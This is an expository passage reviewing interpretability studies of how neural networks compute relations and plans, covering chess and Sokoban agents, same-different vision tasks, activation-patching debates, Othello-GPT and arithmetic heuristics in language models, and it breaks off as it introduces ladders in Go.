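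Leela therefore seems to hold information about both lines, but the result does not show that it compares them. Probabilities have to add up to one, so lowering one move's logit raises the probability of the other. If two moves have a probability of 50% each and a patch lowers the second move's logit by 1, the first move's probability rises to 73% even if its logit stays the same. L12H12 also appeared to process the two lines independently. Leela may score each move separately, so that only the softmax at the end compares them.

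Cruz also tested Leela on puzzles of the 112 type in which two different first moves both force checkmate on the third move. The Lichess set contained none, so Cruz composed some by hand. Leela did not always choose a checkmating line, even in fairly simple positions. Cruz suggests that such positions may be so rare that they never appeared in Leela's training. Their absence from Lichess is poor evidence of rarity, because puzzles there are supposed to have only one winning first move. If the positions were new to Leela, the failures would be some evidence for pattern recognition. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

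### Tracing a move through sparse features

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to describe more of the steps in between. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network with 15 layers and 32 heads per layer. For each attention and feed-forward part, they trained a substitute that reproduces its output on each square as a sum of 30 features chosen from 16,384. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here" or "our bishop can reach this square".

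To trace a move, they remove one active feature at a time from BT4's residual stream and measure how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and connect two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one's activation by more than 10%. They call the resulting network of features a reasoning pathway.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 defends the black knight on g7 but not the pawn on h7. BT4 gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%. One feature, which marks squares that an enemy rook covers, was active on g7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability fell to 9.3%. This edit is more informative than removing a whole head because it inserts one specific false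 relation between two pieces and has the effect that relation should have.

In the same position, removing White's pawn on g2 raised the probability BT4 gave the checkmate from 28.8% to 91.7%, although the queen's capture ends the game with or without that pawn. Removing only the feature that detects the pawn had nearly the same effect. Most of the change came from the other moves. The checkmate's logit rose by 1.6, while those of its two main rivals fell by 4.6 and 3.4. Lin and colleagues explain this as overvaluing defence, but a network that had fully worked out the checkmate would choose it without a drop in the rivals' logits.

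They also retraced the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6. The pathway contained features for the pawn that defends g6, a group of features for a rook attack from h4, and a late feature that carries information from h4 back to g6. This agrees with what Jenner and colleagues found in an older Leela network and adds some of the intermediate steps, but only for one position.

Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's two preferred moves by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of each 100. It was 1.63% when BT4 strongly preferred one move and 8.39% when the two were close. Features also affected others in the same move's pathway far more than those in the other move's pathway.

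They interpret this as parallel reasoning about different moves. However, some of the separation follows from the design of the output stage. By the last layers, nearly all the influential features lie on the two squares that determine a move's logit, so moves between different squares can share very few of them. When the two moves started from the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7%.

The substitutes are also imperfect. They capture more than 60% of the variation in each part's output, but not all of it, and Lin and colleagues could not interpret every feature. BT4's results on checkmate puzzles are also inconclusive. It solved 99.6% of checkmates in one move, 89.0% of those in three and 70.7% of those in five, this time counting only the solver's moves. We would expect this decline if the network could look only a limited distance ahead, but also if it relied on patterns, since any particular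 long combination is rarer in training than a short one.

### Plans that researchers can edit in Sokoban

Researchers have come closer to describing an algorithm in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The networks are recurrent, meaning they apply the same layers repeatedly before each move. They learned by trial and error, without a separate program to predict the effect of each move.

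Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. They trained one set of linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, and another set to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move.

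Bush and colleagues then edited these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where the routes divide. After edits in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

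Random directions are a weak control, as the experiments with pins showed, and the 27.8% result suggests that disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to divert the agent. But the measured outcome is much more specific than a change in one move's score, because the agent had to solve the whole level by the chosen route. The probes also often showed the rest of the plan changing to match the edit.

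*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a similar plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the network builds it. Particular channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board, stand for moves in a single direction. A high number on a square in the "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

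The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can replace it. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

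The researchers tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also used the account to make the network plan further. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied its route-extending weights by 1.4.

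The Sokoban network uses the same weights to extend a route anywhere on the board, including on boards larger than any in training, which a list of memorised routes would not do. Researchers have no comparable account of Leela's weights. Such an account is easier to produce for Sokoban because a plan can be drawn on the board as a set of arrows, whereas a chess line has to allow for an opponent and for squares that different pieces occupy in turn.

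## Same or different: comparing objects the network has never seen

Judging whether two objects in a picture are the same is the cleanest visual test of relational computation. As the proof about red and blue objects showed, no sum of separate scores for the two objects can determine the answer. Experimenters can show every object equally often in matching and mixed pairs, so that neither object alone predicts the answer. They can also introduce new shapes to test the substitution condition directly. The task is easy for many animals, and even honeybees can learn it.

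### Networks that failed and networks that transferred

Kim, Ricci and Serre reported in 2018 that convolutional networks had difficulty judging whether two objects were the same or different. In 2022, Puebla and Bowers found that even large pretrained ones did well only on shapes similar to those in training.

The training method turned out to matter as much as the design. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small convolutional networks on ten versions of the task, each with its own type of shape. With ordinary training, the networks mostly stayed at chance, even on types of shape they had trained on. The experimenters then used the same pictures for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a little practice can adapt to any of the versions. If L(t) is the loss on version t and α a small step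 size, the two methods minimise:

ordinary training: Σ L(t) at the weights φ

meta-learning: Σ L(t) at the weights θ − α∇L(t)(θ)

A network with six convolutional layers now scored almost perfectly on all ten versions. When the experimenters left one type of shape out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was around 95% or higher for all but three types. So the design of these networks does not prevent them from learning the relation. But the method lets a network adapt to four to ten labelled examples of each type before the test, so the test shapes were not entirely unfamiliar.

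In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) allowed no such practice. They took networks pretrained on large collections of images, trained them further on one kind of object and tested them on others. The vision transformer from CLIP, a network that matches captions to images, performed best. The table gives its median accuracy over five runs on objects it had not seen in training.

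| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The first row is strong evidence of a general comparison, while the third row looks like a shortcut. In training, coloured shapes that differed always differed in colour, texture and shape at once, so a network could answer correctly by comparing any one of these. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore tested the networks on pairs that matched in only some respects. A vision transformer without pretraining answered "same" for 86% of pairs that matched only in colour and 15% of those that matched only in shape. CLIP's vision transformer answered "same" for 12% of pairs that matched only in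 colour, but for 89% of those that matched in colour and texture.

Both networks compared objects, but not in the way the task was meant to test. A network can use one relation as a shortcut for another, as with word overlap between sentences. These networks' preference resembles the texture bias found in object recognition.

### Two tasks and two stages

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) examined how such networks make the comparison. They combined 16 shapes with 16 colours to make 256 objects. In their discrimination task, a picture contains two objects, and the right answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. Each object's pixels vary randomly around its colour, so comparing single pixels does not work.

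The relational match-to-sample task presents two pairs of objects. The right answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If a matching pair counts as +1 and a mismatched pair as −1, the answer is the product of the two, so the network has to compare the results of two comparisons, which children under six struggle to do.

After training on 6,400 pictures, CLIP's vision transformer scored 99.3% on discrimination and 98.3% on match-to-sample. A version that divides the picture into larger patches scored 95.8% and 90.5% on the same two tasks with objects of entirely new shapes and colours.

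Lepori and colleagues then measured how much of each attention head's weight goes from an object's patches to anything outside it. In the first half of CLIP's twelve layers, most heads attend within the object. Attention within objects peaks at layer 3, counting from 0, and attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6. In match-to-sample, attention between the two objects of a pair peaks at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaks later. They call the early layers the perceptual stage and the later layers the relational stage.

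A network can do well without this division into stages, and having it doesn't guarantee success. MAE, which was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, showed no clear stages but scored 98.0% on discrimination and 93.4% on match-to-sample. DINOv2, another pretrained network, showed both stages on photorealistic pictures of objects on a table but got only 48.0% of them right, compared with 93.9% for CLIP. Attention shows where information moves in a network, but not what that information is.

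### Swapping one object's colour

To find out what the early layers pass on, Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This is a form of activation patching that learns which part of an activation to copy. Suppose we want to find where the network stores colour:

1. Take a base picture of an orange cross and a brown cross. The right answer is "different", but only because of the colours.
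2. Take a source picture that contains a brown object. The right answer here is also "different", so copying the network's verdict from this picture would change nothing.
3. At one layer, rotate the vectors of the orange cross and the brown source object into a new set of coordinates. Replace some of the cross's coordinates with those of the source object, then rotate the result back.
4. Run the remaining layers. If the replaced coordinates hold colour and nothing else, the network should treat both crosses as brown and answer "same".
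5. Adjust the rotation and the choice of coordinates, but not the network, until this works for as many training examples as possible. Then test the edit on new pictures.

If R is the rotation and m a list of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates to replace, the edited vector is

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ R h(base) + m ∘ R h(source)]

where ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The rotation is necessary because a network may store colour in a combination of many activations rather than in a few of them.

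Lepori and colleagues also trained edits that turn "same" into "different", and repeated the procedure for shape. In CLIP's early layers, the edits could change either property without disturbing the other. From layer 5 on, they worked no better than chance. The information had probably moved elsewhere by then, as with the cues that Wang and Lu traced.

As a control, they copied from the wrong object in the source picture. If that object is green, the two crosses still differ in colour and the answer should remain "different". This control did no better than chance, so the trained edit does not simply reverse the network's answer.

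### The dormant-pathway dispute

A learned edit can succeed even if the network never uses the direction it changes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the output doesn't depend on the first unit and the second is zero for every input. An input of 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we copy only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second run into the first, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5. The difference between the inputs along this direction comes from the first unit, and the edit moves part of it into the second unit, which is normally zero.

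They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Patching one whole feed-forward layer increased the right name's lead over the wrong one by 8%, but patching a single learned direction in that layer reduced the lead by 46.7%. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The same restriction made much less difference for a direction learned in the residual stream, where the reduction fell from 140.7% to 127.5%.

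Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the method in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same answer, so one that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

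Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the right one. They calculate that only 20% of its effect remains, which would mean that the check rejects a good direction. But they do not rescale the remaining part of the direction, which is proportional to (0, 2, 1), to length 1. With that rescaling, patching gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. The misleading direction leaves the same remainder, so it also passes. The check therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with a single output.

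Wu and colleagues' advice on testing is more useful. They recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on others. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained a direction on a single pair of facts, which could tie it to one particular answer. Atticus Geiger, an author of distributed alignment search and of the reply, later became a co-author of the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

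Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, put the problem in more general terms. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and w the direction in which the output responds most strongly. For small changes, copying the part along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

effect(d) = (d·w)(d·Δ)

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying each one add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying everything has an effect of 1, but copying only the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, because copying the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying everything has no effect, but copying only the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5 through the dormant pathway described earlier.

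In experiments on language models, the usual training loss favoured such directions because it kept rewarding larger effects. Training the directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess. The large effect of a learned direction may therefore reflect how researchers trained the direction more than how the network works.

Lepori and colleagues avoided some of these problems by editing the residual stream and testing on new pictures. Their edit also changes only one object, so the right answer depends on whether the new colour matches the other object's. A dormant pathway towards "same" or "different" could not produce answers that depend on this match, so the later layers must be comparing something. It is less certain that the network normally uses the edited coordinates for colour. Copying the object's entire vector from a source object of the same shape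 would provide the reference that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

### Invented colours and shapes

The most informative test in the study replaces the colour or shape of both objects with invented vectors the network has never encountered. If two crosses differ only in colour, Lepori and colleagues write the same vector into the colour coordinates of both, and the network's answer should become "same". If the crosses match, they write a different vector into each, and the answer should become "different". A network that relied on a table of stored pairs would have no entry for these vectors.

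They made the vectors in four ways:

| How they made the vector | Does the comparison still work? |
|---|---|
| Adding the vectors of two known objects | Well |
| Averaging the vectors of two known objects | Partly |
| Drawing each number separately from the range seen in known objects | Poorly |
| Drawing each number from a standard normal distribution | No |

The edits worked best in layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage. The first result is good evidence that the network isn't relying on memorised pairs, since the sum of two colour vectors need not represent any colour in the training set.

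The gap between sums and averages also shows that the comparison depends on more than the direction of the vectors, since an average is half of the corresponding sum and points in the same direction. Two averages are only half as far apart as the two sums, so part of the difficulty may be that averages are harder to tell apart.

The two failures are harder to interpret. Drawing each number separately destroys any connection between the numbers, so the comparison may fail only because the combination is unnatural. Ablations have the same problem. In the main network, the experimenters also copied one drawn vector into all four patches of an object, whereas sums and averages kept a separate vector for each patch. That difference can't explain much, because the results were similar in the version of CLIP where each object fills only one patch.

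The comparison is thus more abstract than a list of known pairs, but less abstract than a rule for any two vectors. It works on a range of representations around those that the early layers normally produce. CLIP can do so well on new objects and still fail on random vectors because its early layers turn a new object into a familiar kind of vector before the later layers compare it. By the substitution condition, the network computes sameness for objects it can represent properly, and we should expect it to fail on others.

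### Editing the judgement itself

In match-to-sample, the network must compute whether each pair matches before it can compare the pairs, so researchers can look for that intermediate result. Lepori and colleagues trained linear probes to read it from a pair's vectors. The probes' accuracy was nearly perfect by around layer 5 and remained so in later layers.

They then took matching pairs and added the probe's direction for "different" to their vectors. At layer 5, CLIP reliably answered as if the pairs did not match. Adding the direction for "same" to matching pairs had little effect, so disturbing the vectors was not enough by itself to change the answer. A single direction worked for pairs with many different shapes and colours, as we would expect if CLIP used a shared component rather than a lookup table.

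The same edit mostly failed in later layers, although the probes were as accurate there as in earlier ones. The objects' vectors still contained the judgement, but the network had probably already copied it to where it was needed. As with pins in the chess network, probe accuracy was a poor predictor of where edits would work.

The edit also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in three other pretrained networks, including MAE. Those three scored between 87.7% and 93.4% on match-to-sample. They may represent sameness differently for different kinds of object, or in a form that adding one vector can't change.

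### Teaching a network to compare

If both stages matter, training a network to develop them should help it learn. Lepori and colleagues tested this by training vision transformers from scratch on 32 of the 256 objects, with each shape in only two colours. They added two training goals. The first required layer 3 to keep shape and colour in separate halves of each vector. The second rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7, and, for match-to-sample, between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

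| Extra goal | Discrimination | Discrimination, new combinations | Match-to-sample | Match-to-sample, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | – | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either goal was enough for discrimination, but match-to-sample needed both. Training on more varied objects did not solve the problem, since networks trained on all 256 scored 80.5% on discrimination but stayed at chance on match-to-sample. Removing the reward for attention between the objects in a pair brought match-to-sample accuracy back to chance, while removing the reward for attention within objects lowered it only from 91.4% to 87.7%.

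The extra goals supply information that the answers "same" and "different" do not contain, including each object's shape and colour and which patches belong together. The experiment therefore shows that this added information is enough for a network to learn the task, but it does not show that pretrained networks succeed for the same reason, and MAE succeeded without clear stages.

Designers can also build the comparison into the network. In *Slot Abstractors*, Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024) changed attention so that the objects' features determine only the attention weights, while the content that heads pass on starts from the objects' positions. Later layers then receive information about how objects relate, but not about what they look like. In one test, a network trains on 5 characters and has to apply the rule to 95 others. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*,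 Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) compared four designs on new visual relations, and one made for relational reasoning generalised better than a standard convolutional network or vision transformer.

### Relations in current vision and vision-language models

Before a network can compare two objects, it has to work out which patches belong to each. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that several pretrained vision transformers represent whether two patches belong to the same object, and that removing this information makes them worse at their tasks. The signal was much weaker in MAE, which fits that model's lack of clear stages.

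According to *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), the signal weakens as the patches get further apart, and part of it reflects the class of the object. Two separate dogs are more likely to count as one object than a dog and a chair. A probe for "same object" may therefore partly detect cues such as nearness and shared class.

Spatial relations such as "left of" require only a subtraction, like "taller than", but the network has to keep track of which object is which. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports that the image-processing parts of vision-language models retain the direction of a spatial relation even though the models' scores don't reflect it. A network that scores low on "left of" may therefore still represent the relation.

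*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on another kind of match-to-sample task. The model gets two sample pictures, both labelled with a made-up name such as "XXX", and must choose which of two other pictures is also an XXX. One choice repeats the samples' pattern, such as small-large-small, with new objects, while the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the test measures whether the model tends to match by pattern or by object.

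GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. The smaller models GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 32% and 43% of cases, and in 83% and 100% when the prompt asked them to think step by step. The strongest models therefore don't have the difficulties that early convolutional networks had, at least with simple patterns. In a harder version, where the relation was having equal numbers of objects, GPT-5.4 chose the relation in 82.5% of cases.

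Minegishi and colleagues compared the activations inside open models for the four pictures. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-9B, the samples more closely resembled the picture with the same objects. After about 30% of the layers, they more closely resembled the picture with the same pattern. The researchers describe this as competition between an early object circuit and a late relational circuit. But some of the apparent competition comes from the scoring, which compares the six similarities between the pictures with two ideal patterns, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) for relations and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) for objects. These patterns have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, so a rise in one score tends to go with a fall in the other.

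They also patched single attention heads in Gemma-4-26B and found one in layer 28 that strongly supported the relational choice and one in layer 12 that supported the object choice. But the second input swapped the positions of the two candidates, which changed the letter of the relational answer from A to B. A head that only carries the chosen letter to the output would have shown the same effect.

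The ablation results also support this. Switching off the three strongest relational heads reduced the model's direct answers to chance. If a relational circuit had been suppressing a competing object circuit, we would expect the model to start choosing the picture with the familiar objects rather than guess. With step-by-step reasoning, the model chose the relational match 100% of the time even with those heads switched off, so it could still find the pattern without them.

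## Many local rules in place of one algorithm

The vision models that compare objects best seem to use the same component for many shapes and colours. Other networks answer a relational question correctly for almost all inputs by adding up the outputs of many narrow rules.

Suppose a network has to judge whether the first of two numbers is larger. If the first is at least 50 and the second is below 50, the answer is yes. Nine rules of this kind, one for each multiple of ten from 10 to 90, detect about 91% of the pairs from 0 to 99 in which the first number is larger. They miss pairs such as 58 and 53, because no multiple of ten separates the two numbers.

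Each rule in this collection depends on both numbers and gives the right answer whenever it applies, so "shortcut" is the wrong word for the collection. "Algorithm" doesn't fit well either, because an algorithm such as subtraction takes the same steps for any pair of numbers, while this collection would need another rule, for 150, to cover 158 and 143.

The collections in real networks are less tidy, because many of their rules are sometimes wrong and other rules correct them.

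### A board rebuilt from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends jointly on the empty square, the enemy discs next to it and the disc at the far end of the line. After a legal move, the trapped discs change colour.

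Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network had to predict the next square played and was given only the list of earlier ones, without the board or the rules. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. Its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

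They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is White. A linear probe can only add separate scores for whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which isn't enough to determine the colour. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that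 linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4 onwards.

Editing the activations showed that the network uses this board. Li and colleagues adjusted them until their probe decoded one disc as the other colour, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. With the linear probe, Nanda got the same result in some positions by reversing the activations along a single direction. The network also seems to encode the board linearly in only one way. When Singh and colleagues removed the directions their probe had used and trained a new one, its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level.

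In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) goes beyond using a separate probe for each square by treating squares and colours as distinct factors. But a model can represent the board in a regular way without computing it in a regular way.

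### How one rule works

A person following a game would update the board after every move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this 59 times in a row, because the finished board for one move becomes available only in the later layers, too late for the early layers to use when they start building the board for the next move.

In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager found evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, rather than with one algorithm. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note from the same project, traces one of these rules. The rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are not empty. The four cells run down one column from A4, at the edge of the board. "Theirs" refers to the player who just moved, because the labels take the point of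 view of the player who moves next.

1. A neuron in the first layer detects that A4 has just been played. This neuron and the input itself both push a neuron in the second layer, L1N421, to fire.
2. Another neuron in the first layer holds L1N421 back if B4 is still empty.
3. If B4 has been played, three attention heads carry that information to the current position and switch off the neuron that holds L1N421 back.
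4. L1N421 fires and shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The note doesn't trace how the network checks C4. The rule also ignores who owned the discs on B4 and C4 and whether a disc at the far end completes the trap, so it can be wrong. The note checked it in 50 games:

| After A4 is played | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 are both "theirs" | 37 | fires correctly |
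| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | stays silent |
| B4, C4 or both are "mine" | 7 | fires wrongly |

In the seven games where the neuron fired wrongly, the network took longer to compute the right owner but did so by the fifth layer. This rule is a shortcut by itself, because occupied squares below A4 are only a cue that the discs there have flipped, but together with the network's other rules it helps produce a board that is almost always right.

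The evidence for this rule is limited. The rule explains only 20% to 25% of one change in the network's estimate for C4, at one move in one game. The note also traces what each neuron contributes without removing any of them.

### Patterns that make a move legal

The later layers use the board to find legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal if a straight line from that square runs through one to six enemy discs and then reaches one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns. The 2024 team found neurons that fire almost exactly when one of a few patterns for a single move is present. In three of the later layers, these neurons covered 75% of all patterns. Removing a pattern neuron before the last layer lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other moves.

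The team's best guess was that the network uses a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm. They also noted that Othello-GPT may be much larger than the task requires, which would give it plenty of capacity to memorise rules.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

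For each square, they then chose two patterns that would each make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They removed the neurons linked to the first pattern and tested the move when only one of the patterns was present. On the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 area, the move's logit fell by 1.85 when the first pattern made it legal and by 0.68 when the second did. If the network used a single procedure to check all directions, the logit should have fallen by about the same amount in both cases.

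But the removal cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in only 34% of cases, so other parts of the network must support the same move. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Jim Maar similarly found neurons that fire when particular discs need to flip, but the network didn't flip discs correctly with those neurons alone. The known rules therefore describe an important part of the computation but not all of it.

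### Arithmetic from ranges, remainders and digits

Some language models seem to do arithmetic in a similar way when they answer without writing out steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models released between 2021 and 2024, mainly Llama3-8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit, not as the separate digits people use in written subtraction.

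Activation patching and probes showed that feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer at the last position. About 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues recorded how strongly each neuron fired for every pair of numbers, then compared the prompts that activated it most with those that fit a simple rule. The rules concerned ranges (a result between 150 and 180), remainders (an even first number) or patterns of digits. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they assigned the neuron to the rule.

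Such rules can combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose a model is computing 226 − 68. One neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, gets all three increases. The first neuron resembles a real one in Llama3-8B, and the other two are invented.

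The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. This figure is somewhat generous, since each neuron could match any of many rules and an overlap of 60% leaves room for exceptions. They also acknowledge that they chose the kinds of rule based on what people can recognise.

Ablation provides better evidence. For each rule, the researchers set the matching neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, with larger average drops on the problems that fit the rule. The model still solved most problems because each one fits several rules. When the researchers removed neurons from all the rules that fit a problem, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from other rules. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching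 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

It is harder to say how much of the model's accuracy the rules explain. Nikankin and colleagues report that the model keeps 96% of its performance when they leave selected components intact and replace every other component's activation with its average. But this figure measures the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit, and the selected components are whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, so it doesn't mean that the named rules explain 96% of correct answers.

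In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so its mistakes were not due to a lack of rules. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

If the neurons respond to quantities, they should also work when the same problem appears in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama-3 models with symbolic problems, word problems and Python code. They found the most important neurons for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists. Removing the shared neurons badly damaged performance in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

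They also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from its activations. The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Both runs had the same numbers and the copied neurons help write the answer, so the copying may only have transferred the finished answer. The experiment shows that the later layers can use that answer in either format, but not that the failed run would have computed it in the same way.

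The neurons' roles were less stable than their importance. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats. The share was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Exact matching is strict because a neuron can belong to several types. The sets for any two formats overlapped by 75% on average. The rules therefore carry over fairly well to new wording, but these results don't show whether they carry over to new numbers.

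### Ladders in Go

Go players place stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A group that loses its last liberty is captured.

In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly leaves a group with one liberty, and the defender extends the group to gain another. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. If one of the defender's stones already stands on the path, the group can connect to it and escape. A network that judges ladders correctly has to relate the start of the ladder to a stone that may be far away.

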